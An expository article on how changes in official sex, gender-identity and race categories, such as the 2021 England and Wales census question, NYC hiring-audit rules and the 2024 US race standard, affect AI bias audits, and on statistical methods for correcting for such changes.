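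Renaming the column wouldn't change that prediction, as long as the software still found the letter, but asking him a new question could. His testosterone level matters more here than his birth certificate or gender identity, because testosterone tends to raise hemoglobin. Albert and Delano recommend recording relevant facts directly, such as hormone status and which organs a patient has. This would also help other patients. For example, women before and after menopause have different estrogen levels but the same F in their records.

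Albert and Delano argue from published studies and do not measure how many predictions change as a result of confusing sex with gender. Freilich and Kesselheim did not test any models. Most people would give the same answer to a question about sex as to one about gender, so a model's average accuracy might hardly change. The errors would fall mainly on transgender and intersex patients, and an auditor cannot find those errors using a dataset that records only M and F.

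## The gender identity question in the 2021 census of England and Wales

Auditors could find such errors if forms asked about gender identity separately from sex. England and Wales were among the first places to try this in a census. In 2021, a voluntary question asked everyone aged 16 or over whether "the gender you identify with" was "the same as your sex registered at birth". People who ticked "No" could write their gender identity in a box. A separate, compulsory question asked whether each person was female or male.

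The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which ran the census, published the first results in January 2023. According to ONS's *Gender identity, England and Wales* (2023), 94% of people answered the question. About 262,000 people, or 0.54% of those aged 16 and over, had a gender identity different from their registered sex. ONS calls everyone in this group trans, including non-binary people.

### Who ticked "No"

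Michael Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, immediately thought the results implausible. His *Counting transgender people in Britain* summarises his 2024 journal article on the census, which argues that the patterns by place, language, education, ethnicity and religion make little sense. They also contradict data on referrals to gender clinics and signatures to a pro-transgender petition. The highest rates were in Newham (1.51%) and Brent (1.31%), two London boroughs with large ethnic minority populations. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024), people whose main language was not English made up 10% of adults but 29% of the trans group. Biggs concludes that the question confused many people, who ticked "No" by mistake.

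The coding rule could not detect such mistakes. ONS explains that its coders ignored the answer to the sex question and coded anyone who ticked "No" and wrote "man" or "male" as a trans man. They did so because some trans men answer "male" to both questions. But a man who is not trans produces the same record if he misreads the question, ticks "No" and writes "male".

Biggs is on the board of Sex Matters, which campaigns for law and data to use biological sex. The group's *The ONS should admit its gender-identity question failed* points out that 68% of the people coded as trans men had answered "male" to the sex question, and 66% of those coded as trans women had answered "female". Those answers came from about 64,000 people, but fewer than 6,000 people have a gender recognition certificate, the document that changes a person's legal sex. The comparison suggests that the question failed but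 doesn't prove it, because trans people without a certificate may still have answered with the sex they live as.

ONS (2025) later sorted the trans responses by how clear they were. Only 32% had a written answer that was clearly trans or differed from the person's answer on sex. Another 45% had no usable written answer, and 23% had one that matched the person's sex. ONS also linked some census records to birth registrations and confirmed that it had wrongly recorded some people as trans, though it could not estimate how many.

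### The ONS defence and the Scottish figures

ONS had tested the question, including in a rehearsal with more than 100,000 households, and found no sign that people systematically misread it. In its first full review of the results, ONS (2023) accepted that some people might have misunderstood the question but offered other explanations. Trans migrants might have chosen the UK for its laws and social acceptance, and people with little English might have correctly ticked "No" but not known what to write in. Some ethnic groups are also younger than average, and young people are more likely to be trans, but the language pattern remained after ONS adjusted for age.

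ONS also argued that the total could be too low. Nearly 3 million people skipped the question, more than ten times the number recorded as trans, and some of them may have been trans. A survey of patients in England gave a figure of 0.65%, similar to the census figure of 0.55%. But its question had very similar wording, so the same people could have misread both.

Scotland's 2022 census provided a better test. It asked, "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?" The form put this question directly after the one on sex, defined "trans", and gave examples of what to write. The table compares the results by language. A response is "unclear" if it had no usable written answer or if the written answer matched the person's sex.

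| Main language and ability in English | Trans, England and Wales | Trans, Scotland | Unclear share of trans responses, England and Wales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English (or Welsh in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% | 60% |
| Another language, speaks English well or very well | 1.48% | 0.65% | 87% |
| Another language, speaks English poorly or not at all | 2.24% | 0.47% | 90% |

If people with another main language in England and Wales had reported being trans at the Scottish rates, the count would have been about 48,000 lower, and the overall figure would have fallen from 0.54% to 0.44%, the same as Scotland's. The calculation is rough because the migrant populations differ and only 232 people in Scotland's weakest-English group said they were trans. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless many respondents misread the question.

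The question used in England and Wales may have missed some trans people whose main language is English and wrongly counted others as trans. These errors would partly cancel in the total, so the close match for this group doesn't show that the question worked. Only 0.06% of people in England and Wales were recorded as non-binary, compared with 0.20% in Scotland, where the form listed "non-binary" as an example.

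### The 2024 change of status

The Scottish results came out in June 2024. On 5 September, ONS asked the regulator to reclassify its gender identity estimates from "accredited official statistics" to "official statistics in development". The regulator agreed a week later, and the figures themselves stayed the same.

The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the question had not worked as intended. It criticised ONS for defending the estimates instead of engaging with the evidence, but found no evidence for the claim that interest groups had captured ONS. It also judged that a national figure of about 1 in 200 was unlikely to be materially misleading. In *The ONS finally admits to flawed trans population statistics*, Biggs took the decision as an admission that the figures were irredeemably flawed.

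The evidence supports the regulator on the national total and Biggs on many of the breakdowns. In its 2025 guidance, ONS advises against using the separate counts of trans men, trans women and non-binary people. It also no longer supports the finding that trans people had fewer qualifications than others, because data from Scotland showed the opposite. It urges caution about comparisons by area, ethnic group and religion, but stands by the broad patterns for age, sexual orientation, health and housing.

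### The Sullivan review and the Supreme Court ruling

The census question on sex was also disputed. A court case led ONS to change its guidance on the question in March 2021, the month of the census. Scotland's census let people answer with their self-declared gender, and For Women Scotland's *Scotland’s Census 2031* says this destroyed the integrity of the data. The two censuses therefore defined "sex" differently, although both offered only "female" and "male" as answers.

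In 2024, the Conservative government asked Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, to review how public bodies collect data on sex and gender. Her first report, in March 2025, recommended that they record biological sex by default and ask about gender identity separately. She argued in part that biological sex means the same thing at all times and in all countries, whereas the rules for changing legal sex vary. This is a good reason to use biological sex in long-running statistics, but as Albert and Delano argue, it is less persuasive for a medical model that needs information about a patient's hormone levels or organs.

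The Labour health secretary, Wes Streeting, responded by telling the National Health Service to stop giving new patient numbers to under-18s who change their recorded gender. Critics objected that a default question about birth sex can force people to reveal that they are trans. They also noted that Sullivan had publicly argued for her position before her appointment. Parallel Parliament's *Gender* (2026) records that an MP asked in February 2026 how ONS would follow the recommendation that "sex should be the default target of any sex question". The minister referred the question to the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees ONS.

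In April 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by For Women Scotland that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, even for someone with a gender recognition certificate. The Act still protects trans people from discrimination under the separate heading of gender reassignment. The ruling is an interpretation of one Act and doesn't determine what a census must ask.

To test for sex discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, a British auditor should compare people by biological sex. A field that records declared gender puts some people in the wrong group for this test, though there are so few trans people that this would barely change the average for men or women. To test for discrimination against trans people, the auditor needs another field, and the census category doesn't exactly match the legal definition of gender reassignment.

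### Plans for the 2031 census

In July 2025, the UK government commissioned another census of England and Wales, and ONS's *Census 2031* consultation included gender identity among its topics. ONS (2026) reports 722 responses and says Parliament will confirm the final questions. ONS has not yet made a final decision on which topics to include.

*Putting the foundations in place to make Census 2031 a success* (Gregory, 2026) describes a test in spring 2027 that will involve 220,000 households. The test won't include gender identity. An ONS spokesman said the new question would not be ready in time, according to a Daily Mail report quoted in a Mumsnet discussion. The test is mainly about how to run the census, and ONS plans separate work on question design, but ONS will miss a chance to try the new question in a large trial.

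Sex Matters wants the form to list options such as "trans woman" and "non-binary" instead of asking people to compare their gender with their registered sex. Australia's August 2026 census used a list, with the options man, woman, nonbinary, another term, and prefer not to answer (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census*).

### How a few mistakes distort an audit

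When a group is small, mistaken answers from even a tiny fraction of everyone else can make up a large share of its recorded members. In a hypothetical population of 100,000, 350 people (0.35%) belong to a group and all say so. If 0.15% of the other 99,650, or about 149 people, tick the group's box by mistake, the recorded group has 499 members, and about 30% of them don't belong in it.

Suppose a model errs on 20% of the true members and 10% of everyone else. The audit would report an error rate for the group of

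0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 10% = 17%

The measured gap is 7 points instead of 10. The same weighted average applies when an agency recodes people from one group to another. If the group made up half the population, the same rate of mistakes would add only 75 outsiders to 50,000 members, and the group's measured error rate would change by less than 0.02 points.

The calculation assumes that the people who ticked the wrong box are like everyone else, but in the census they probably had weaker English than average. If the model scores written job applications and makes errors on 30% of these people, the group's measured error rate is 23%, and the audit overstates the gap instead of understating it.

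An auditor could count only people whose written answers clearly show they are trans. That would remove most of the mistakes but exclude trans people who left the box blank. It would also make the group younger, because 74% of people aged 16 to 25 who ticked "No" wrote something, compared with 50% of older people who ticked it.

In an audit of 10,000 people, the recorded group would also have only about 50 members, so an error rate of 17% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With that margin, the auditor could not tell whether the model treated the group differently.

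### Audits by gender identity

No published AI audit appears to have used the 2021 census answers to define its groups. Audits are more likely to use other data collected with the same question, because the UK government recommends it as the standard for other surveys. An employer that copies the question onto a job application form could reproduce the census errors in its own records. The regulator has asked ONS to test the standard further and warn its users about the limitations.

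Audits that compare people by gender identity usually collect their own data. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial face analysis services on Instagram photographs grouped by hashtags such as "transman". The services gave the right gender for about 98% of the women and men, 87% of the trans women and 71% of the trans men. They were wrong about every non-binary person because they could answer only "male" or "female". A hashtag is closer than a stranger's guess to a person's own description, but people who use such hashtags may not be typical of trans people.

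A more recent example is Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (2025), which contains images of 1,981 people who reported their own pronouns. An auditor can use it to compare how well a system works for people who use "she", "he" or "they". But a trans woman who uses "she" is in the same group as most other women, so the auditor can't tell from pronouns alone how well the system works for trans people.

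Developers can test language models without personal records. BBQ, a 2022 question set they have used to look for stereotypes, includes questions that describe someone as transgender. The wording of each question defines the group, so nobody can be misclassified. However, the results show how a model responds to the word, and may reveal little about how it treats a trans applicant whose documents never mention being trans.

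Most audits of hiring software have no gender identity field. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to publish comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by gender identity. Its rules also let auditors leave a category out of the main comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Under a similar rule for gender identity, an auditor could leave trans applicants out of that comparison even if the employer had recorded every applicant's gender identity correctly.

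When a dataset has no gender identity field, auditors generally use the recorded sex or infer gender from first names. Name-based tools usually return only "male" or "female", so they cannot identify trans people as a group. Health researchers sometimes search records for diagnosis codes or phrases that suggest a patient is trans, but this misses patients who have never discussed it with a doctor. Recruiting volunteers who describe their own gender gives better labels, but the sample may not resemble the people the system will be used on.

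## Rules for AI behaviour that depend on official categories

New York City's law on hiring tools takes its race and sex categories from a federal form that employers fill in, so a revision of that form can change what an auditor in New York has to calculate. Other rules for AI systems list the groups themselves, or forbid discrimination without naming any groups.

### Fixed lists, pointers and purposes

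A rule can refer to categories in three ways:

- A fixed list names the groups in the rule itself. When the official list changes, the rule stays as it was until someone amends it.
- A pointer adopts whatever list another body publishes. The rule then changes whenever that body revises its list, and may stop working if the body abolishes it.
- A purpose states an aim, such as not treating people worse because of their race, and gives no list. The duty survives any change in the official categories, but someone has to choose groups before anyone can measure compliance.

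In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it doesn't list the races it covers. Since 1966, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has required larger private employers to count their workers by race and sex on a form called the EEO-1. But according to the form's instructions, its designations "do not control who is protected" by Title VII.

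The commission has changed those designations several times, according to its proposal to abolish the form (EEOC, 2026). The first EEO-1 counted four minority groups and recorded no race for anyone else. People with origins in Southeast Asia or the Indian subcontinent belonged to none of the four. A 1973 form for state and local governments classified them as White, and by 1978 the EEO-1 listed Southeast Asians under "Asian or Pacific Islander". Until 2005 the commission preferred employers to judge a worker's race by looking. It then made self-identification the preferred method and added a category for two or more races.

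Title VII protected Indian American job applicants throughout the 1970s. An audit that used the government's 1973 categories would have counted them as White and could have missed discrimination against them.

Official categories can hide discrimination even when nobody revises them. The EEOC points out that its categories can be used to compare Asian and White workers, but not Koreans and Indians. Suppose a hiring tool selects 20 of 100 Korean applicants, 80 of 100 Indian applicants and half of the White applicants. The Asian and White rates are both 50%, so an audit using these categories finds no gap.

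### Hiring audits in New York City

Under Local Law 144 of 2021, a New York City employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "category" as any category that employers must report on the EEO-1 under section 1602.7 of the federal employment regulations.

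For each category, the auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors compare groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and auditors often use that figure as a benchmark.

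The city's rule refers to the EEO-1 form for its categories. The form takes its definitions of race from SPD 15, the federal standard, according to JD Supra's *OMB Announced Finalized Overhaul to Federal Race & Ethnicity Data Collection Standards* (2024). The 2024 version of that standard separates Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) people from White people, but the city's sample tables use the older set of seven groups. Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) states that the EEOC added a MENA option to the EEO-1 in 2024. This seems to confuse the form with the federal standard. The EEOC's own account of its changing categories doesn't mention such an addition.

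An invented example shows what the new category could reveal. A tool selects 200 of the 400 applicants recorded as White. Under the 2024 standard, 100 of those 400 applicants would be recorded as MENA, and the tool selects 30 of them. It also selects 84 of the 200 Black applicants.

| Category scheme | Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
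| 1997 standard | White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1997 standard | Black | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 2024 standard | White | 300 | 170 | 56.7% | 1.00 |
| 2024 standard | MENA | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.53 |
| 2024 standard | Black | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.74 |

The old list hid the ratio of 0.53. The ratio for Black applicants also falls below 0.8, although no Black applicant changed category and the tool made the same decisions. Every group's ratio depends on the selection rate of the most selected group, and that rate rose when MENA applicants were no longer counted in that group.

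Most real audits would show less, because MENA people are only about 1% of the US population and auditors may omit groups below the city's 2% threshold from the impact ratios. If only 10 of the 400 applicants were MENA and the tool selected 3 of them, they would be 1.7% of all applicants, and the White rate would rise to 50.5%. The auditor could then omit their ratio of 0.59. The published summary would still have to give the number of MENA applicants, their selection rate and the reason for leaving them out, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

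#### The form's sex options

The EEO-1 used to let employers report nonbinary workers voluntarily. In 2025 the EEOC sought to remove that option to comply with the January order on sex. According to the law firm Proskauer, the change applied to the form's instruction booklet, not its data template. JD Supra's *EEOC Eliminates Option to Include Nonbinary Employees in EEO-1 Reports* confirms that the published booklet now offers "only binary options (i.e., male or female)".

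This probably didn't change any audits in New York. In 2023, when the voluntary option still existed, the city's sample tables already had only male and female rows. Auditors must publish the number of people they left out because their category was unknown, and nonbinary applicants are presumably counted in that total, along with people who gave no answer.

#### If the form disappears

In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 and related reports (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). In its announcement, the EEOC (2026) said the reports cost employers almost $275 million a year and the agency almost $4 million. In the proposal, the EEOC also argues that the categories are arbitrary, that the reports tempt employers to discriminate to correct imbalances, and that compulsory classification by race may violate the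 Constitution.

The history of the categories supports the charge that they are arbitrary. That is a reason to revise them or read the counts with care, but a weaker reason to stop counting, because broad categories can still reveal some disparities. Deborah Vagins of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objects that discrimination doesn't go away when nobody assesses it and only becomes harder to prove. The commission answers that it can demand an employer's records when it investigates a complaint. But the proposal would also end employers' duty to keep the records they need for these reports, so some might have few records to provide.

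The proposal would break New York City's reference to the EEOC's regulations in two ways. Employers would no longer have to report any categories, so the city's definition, read literally, would cover none. The EEOC also plans to renumber its regulations. Section 1602.7, which the city cites, would then contain what is now section 1602.36, an exemption for schools from a record-keeping rule.

A court might well decide that the city meant the last version of the form. The city could also avoid the question by listing the seven groups and two sexes in its own rule instead of referring to the form, or by referring to a state report. Brightmine's *EEO-1 Reporting Likely to End* notes that a Massachusetts reporting law took effect in 2025 and that a Colorado one will follow in July 2027. But under the Massachusetts law, employers submit a copy of their federal report, so that law depends on the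 same form.

Auditors could also run short of data. Morgan Lewis warns that a final rule would remove employers' main justification for collecting data on race and sex. The city's guidance doesn't allow auditors to infer missing answers, so they would count applicants without a recorded race as unknown and leave them out of the comparison. Employers must still report until a rule is final, but the EEOC was expected to open its 2026 collection in May and did not.

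The law's practical reach is limited. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports on only 18. Employers can decide for themselves whether their software counts as a covered tool, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. Either way, changing the categories would alter few published audits.

### Insurance tests in Colorado and New York State

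A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability, gender identity and several other traits. In 2023 the state's Division of Insurance drafted a test to carry out the law for life insurers, but it covered only race and ethnicity and used a fixed list of four groups: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and White. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race with BIFSG, which uses first names, surnames and addresses, and then compare the groups. If a group's approval rate differed significantly from the White rate, and by at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to look for the variables responsible.

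Under that draft, an Iranian American would stay in the White group regardless of the federal standard. Native American and multiracial applicants would have no group. A practical reason to omit them is that inferring race from surnames and addresses barely works for either group, as the CFPB's test showed.

The groups on the draft's list can also change, because the draft names them but doesn't set the rule for coding people into them. BIFSG relies on census tables, so an insurer that updated the tables would adopt the 2020 change in race coding without any amendment by Colorado. To keep the groups constant, the regulation would also have to name the edition of the tables.

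In a 2024 circular letter, New York State's Department of Financial Services told insurers to check whether their models have disproportionate adverse effects on protected classes, as existing law defines them. Insurers need to check only the classes for which they have data or can reasonably infer it with accepted statistical methods. The department suggests several measures, including a ratio like New York City's, but leaves much of the choice to insurers.

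An insurer could therefore test MENA customers separately without waiting for a regulator. It could instead count them as White and miss a gap as large as the one in the hiring example. Two insurers with identical models could publish different results without either making an arithmetical mistake.

### The federal order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance in December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

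Under the truth-seeking principle, models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (Government Executive, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules, and the memo also prompts them to review existing contracts and modify those that don't comply. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the two principles on to its purchasing staff in May. Lawfare notes that the memo applies specifically to large language models, so it wouldn't cover a simpler program that scores job applications.

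The order's stated purpose is to oppose models that suppress or distort facts about race or sex, but it doesn't list races or define sex. An agency might use the definition of sex in the January 2025 order. The purchasing rule would then depend on a definition that a later president could replace.

Suppose an employee asks an agency's chatbot whether a trans woman is female in official records. She is not female by the January 2025 order's definition or under Britain's Equality Act, but she could answer "female" in Scotland's 2022 census. An answer that explains all this is accurate and seems to satisfy the truth-seeking principle. But the AI order's preamble lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it objects to. An official could see the mention of self-declared gender as a breach of neutrality, and the two principles don't settle whether it is one.

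The order's documented effects are on agency policies and contract terms. To avoid losing federal business, a developer might plausibly also train a model to give only one official definition. But no published comparison appears to show that the order has changed any model's answers about race or sex categories.

### What developers' specifications leave open

AI developers also set rules against discrimination. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec state that a model acting on someone's behalf should take special care not to discriminate against protected groups or break applicable laws. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, states that Claude should refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against its users on the basis of protected characteristics.

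Neither document reproduces an official list of races or sexes. Both rely on law for part of their meaning, and the groups the law protects vary by country and year. In this respect they are pointers, like New York City's rule. A lawyer applying that rule can open the current form, but a model applying its specification without looking anything up has only what it learned in training. In practice, it relies on a fixed, undated list assembled from whatever texts were common in the training data.

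The two documents set similar rules for contested questions. OpenAI wants its models to describe the significant views fairly, giving each attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and use neutral terms on political subjects, but to state plainly what the evidence shows when it is clear. Presenting several views suits a contested question, such as whether a government ought to record gender identity, but would only confuse people who ask a factual one, such as whether the 2024 federal standard has a MENA category.

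The documents also rank whose instructions a model should follow. The developer comes first, then the business that deploys the model, then the user. A statistics agency is not in this ranking, so the model should treat its definitions as facts to report, unless a law requires their use or someone in the ranking asks for them. A hospital could instruct a model to write "sex" in every summary and to use the hospital's own definition, and the model would normally comply under either specification. The case is harder when a user asks what the "sex" column means. If the hospital collected answers about gender identity, calling them birth sex would mislead the user, and both companies want their models to be honest.

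### Answers that depend on the date or the country

Many questions about categories have no correct answer until someone supplies a date, a country or a form. The cases in this table all have a short answer that is easy to give and partly wrong:

| Question | Short answer | More accurate answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do US official statistics count Iranian Americans as White? | Yes | Yes in the American Community Survey, but not under the 2024 standard. |
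| Did the US multiracial population more than triple between 2010 and 2020? | Yes | The recorded share did, but partly because the Census Bureau changed its method. |
| Does "sex" in British official use mean biological sex? | Yes | Yes in the Equality Act. Scotland's 2022 census accepted self-declared gender. |

The definition a model should use depends on the task. For an old record, it should use the list in force at the time, just as a retired diagnosis code can be correct in an old hospital file. For a form someone is filling in today, it should use the receiving organisation's list. If the user wants to know how to describe a particular person, that person's own description is usually a better guide than either list.

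A model that attached this history to every mention of race would be tiresome, and most people fall into the same category under every scheme. It makes sense to mention the date or country only when it would change the answer. If a user asks how the census counts someone from Sweden, the model can simply answer "White".

Tests of outdated knowledge suggest that models don't reliably use the latest facts in their training data. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions whose answers change over time. The training data for Meta's LLaMA 2 ran into 2022, but the model mostly gave answers that had been correct around 2019. Training it further to answer as of 2022 improved its accuracy considerably, so it already had some of the newer facts but wasn't using them.

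LLaMA 2 is now several generations old, and the questions it was tested on were about general facts, not official categories. Still, there is reason to expect a similar problem with race, because the 1997 categories were the federal standard for 27 years and appear in far more text than the 2024 ones. A model could easily describe the older list as current. It could also wrongly assume that every agency adopted the new list in 2024, when the American Community Survey and the EEO-1 did not.

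No published test appears to have measured how often language models make either mistake. The medical coding benchmarks come closest, but most don't count outdated codes separately. A test for race categories would need to include the same question with different dates and countries, to see whether the model's answer changes when it should, and once with no date or country, to see which list of categories the model uses by default.

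Letting a model search the web would help with revisions made after its training, but it would also expose the model to other people's mistakes. If a model looked up the EEO-1's categories and found the recent page from Morgan Lewis, a well-known law firm, it would probably report, very likely wrongly, that the form has had a MENA option since 2024.

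## Methods for detecting and correcting a change of category

Government statisticians have long dealt with changing categories. The US, for example, has classified deaths under ten revisions of the ICD since 1900. Their main method is double coding, in which they code the same records under both the old scheme and the new one. Because the people and the year are the same, any difference between the two counts comes from the change in definition.

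### Comparability ratios for causes of death

US death records moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 1999. To measure the effect, the National Center for Health Statistics recoded deaths from 1996 in ICD-10. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reports preliminary results for 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths. Software did almost all the recoding. It rejected about 20% of the records, including many that mentioned rare causes or complications of surgery, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of the rejected records by hand. The preliminary results are therefore least reliable for causes that the software handles badly.

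For each cause of death, they calculated

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new revision ÷ deaths assigned to it under the old one

Under ICD-9, for example, 1,346 of the deaths counted as viral hepatitis. Under ICD-10, 1,123 did, which gives a ratio of 0.83.

The final ratios in CDC's *Comparability ratio* range from 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia to 1.58 for Alzheimer disease. The number of deaths attributed to pneumonia fell mostly because of a new coding rule. A death certificate often lists several conditions, and coders or software must select one as the underlying cause. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did. If a certificate lists both cancer and pneumonia, cancer is now more likely to be selected as the underlying cause, even though the doctor wrote the same words.

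An analyst can use the ratio to convert old counts to the new basis. Suppose a state recorded 10,000 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 7,100 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.6974 gives 6,974, so deaths rose by about 2%, although the unadjusted counts show a fall of 29%.

The comparability ratio measures only the net change. If 200 of 1,000 deaths leave a category and 200 others enter it, the ratio is exactly 1, but a fifth of the deaths in the category are different. A model trained to predict that cause would have learned from many labels that no longer apply. The National Center for Health Statistics also released the double-coded records, which researchers can use to count the deaths that moved in each direction.

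CDC also warns that the ratios may not suit particular age, race or sex groups, because these groups die of different mixtures of causes. This matters for any model that predicts individual risk. A developer with an old model of Alzheimer deaths could correct the average by multiplying every prediction by 1.58, but this would raise every patient's predicted risk by the same proportion, even though the new rules probably affect some kinds of patient much more than others.

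### Bridged race estimates

Race statistics needed a more complex correction after the 2000 census. That census was the first to let people report more than one race, but most states' death certificates still allowed only one. To calculate a death rate for Black Americans, statisticians therefore had to divide deaths recorded under the 1977 standard by a population counted under the 1997 standard.

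The National Center for Health Statistics adjusted for a change in race categories by "bridging", which means estimating how many multiracial people would have chosen each race if they could choose only one. *Bridging Between Two Standards for Collecting Information on Race and Ethnicity* (Parker, Schenker and colleagues, 2004) describes the method, which relied on a national health survey that let people report several races and then asked which one best represented them. Between 1997 and 2000, 4,898 respondents reported more than one race, and 3,956 of them chose one of the four races in the 1977 standard.

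The statisticians used these answers to fit logistic regression models, which estimate the probability of each choice. The models took account of a person's age, sex and Hispanic origin, the region, how urban the county was, and its racial make-up. The statisticians then applied the probabilities to the census counts for each county. For the country as a whole, this divided the three largest two-race groups as follows:

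| Races reported | Assigned to White | Assigned to the other race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black and White | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, and White | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander, and White | 59.1% | 40.9% |

A cruder method, equal allocation, assigns half of each two-race group to each race. The two methods gave similar death rates for most groups. For Black people, the age-adjusted rate was 1,122 per 100,000 with the models and 1,126 with equal allocation. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, it was 698 with the models and 569 with equal allocation, because equal allocation added many more multiracial people to a small population without adding any deaths.

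The share of Black-and-White people whom the models assigned to the White category ranged from nearly zero in some states to more than half in others, which the national averages also did not show.

Bridging became less necessary as states changed their death certificates to meet the 1997 standard, which all of them had adopted by 2018. The method was also ageing, since the estimates for 2020 still used proportions from the 1997–2000 survey, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Documentation for Vintage 2020 Bridged-Race Postcensal Population Estimates for Calculating Vital Rates*. The agency stopped its yearly releases with that edition. Its *U.S. Census Populations With Bridged Race Categories* announced that the series would end after one last set of revised figures for 2010 to 2019.

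The old proportions would be a poor way to undo the 2020 census change because they describe people who reported several races themselves. In 2020, census coders added races to the records of people who had ticked only one box. On average, bridging would assign 63% of the people coded as Black and White to Black. That assignment would be wrong for white immigrants who ticked only White and wrote "South African".

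Neither comparability ratios nor bridging can recover an individual's category. Parker and colleagues say they aim to approximate group sizes, not to predict what each person would have answered. In the survey, 28% of Black-and-White respondents chose no single race even when the interviewer asked for one, so some people may not have a single-race answer to recover.

### Correcting a model with a misclassification matrix

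Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem with noisy labels, which are training labels that sometimes differ from the category a model is supposed to learn. If they know how often each kind of disagreement occurs, they can correct for it during training. The same method can be applied to a change of category by treating the old code as the noisy label and the new definition as the true category. A double-coded sample provides the rates of disagreement.

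Suppose a hospital has 10,000 old records and wants a model that predicts a disease under a new definition. It double-codes a sample and gets this misclassification matrix:

| Under the new definition | Has the old code | Does not have the old code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the disease | 80% | 20% |
| Does not have the disease | 5% | 95% |

In the full set of old records, 12.5% of patients have the code. If p is the share who have the disease under the new definition, then

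0.80 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.125

so p = 0.075 ÷ 0.75 = 10%. The hospital can estimate that 1,000 of the patients meet the new definition, although 1,250 have the old code.

Developers can build the same equation into a model's training. For each patient, the model produces a probability q of having the disease under the new definition. The software converts q to the probability of having the old code, 0.80q + 0.05(1 − q), and compares that figure with the code in the record. If 35% of patients with certain symptoms have the old code, the model fits them best when q is 40%. It therefore learns to predict disease under the new definition from records that use the old code.

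Even with a perfect matrix, the correct label for an individual patient remains uncertain. In this example, a patient with the old code has a 64% chance of meeting the new definition, and a patient without it has a 2.3% chance. Giving each patient the most likely label would therefore leave every label unchanged.

The correction also assumes that the rates in the matrix apply to every kind of patient. Suppose 10% of patients in another hospital have the disease, but only 60% of them received the old code. Using the first hospital's matrix would give an estimate of 7.3%. This assumption is a serious weakness, since Nelson and colleagues found that changes in the use of diagnosis codes differed widely between sites in a single health system. Separate matrices for each site or racial group would help, but each needs its own double-coded sample.

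The method also works badly when the old code is only weakly related to the new category. The calculation above divides by 0.75, the difference between 80% and 5%, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of 1.3 points in the estimate. If the two rates were 30% and 25%, the same one-point error would produce an error of 20 points.

### Training when a category splits

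When one category is split into several, the old labels are still correct but too broad. A developer can pay people to relabel old examples with the narrower categories, or to label new examples and leave the old ones unchanged. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) compared these choices in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, assuming that relabeling an old example costs the same as labeling a new one.

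One of their tests used photographs of living things. In the first period, 50,000 images had labels for 123 broad biological groups, called orders. In the second, the labels were 810 species. The researchers continued training the first period's model in several ways and measured its average accuracy across species:

| Images and labels used in the second period | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The 50,000 old images, relabelled by species | 71.3% |
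| 50,000 new images, labelled by species | 73.6% |
| The new images by species, and the old ones by order | 83.0% |
| The same, using the links between orders and species | 84.3% |
| All 100,000 images, labelled by species | 84.5% |

Labelling new images was slightly better than relabelling old ones, but most of the gain came from using both sets. With the best method, the model did almost as well as if someone had relabelled everything. The result held over four successive sets of labels.

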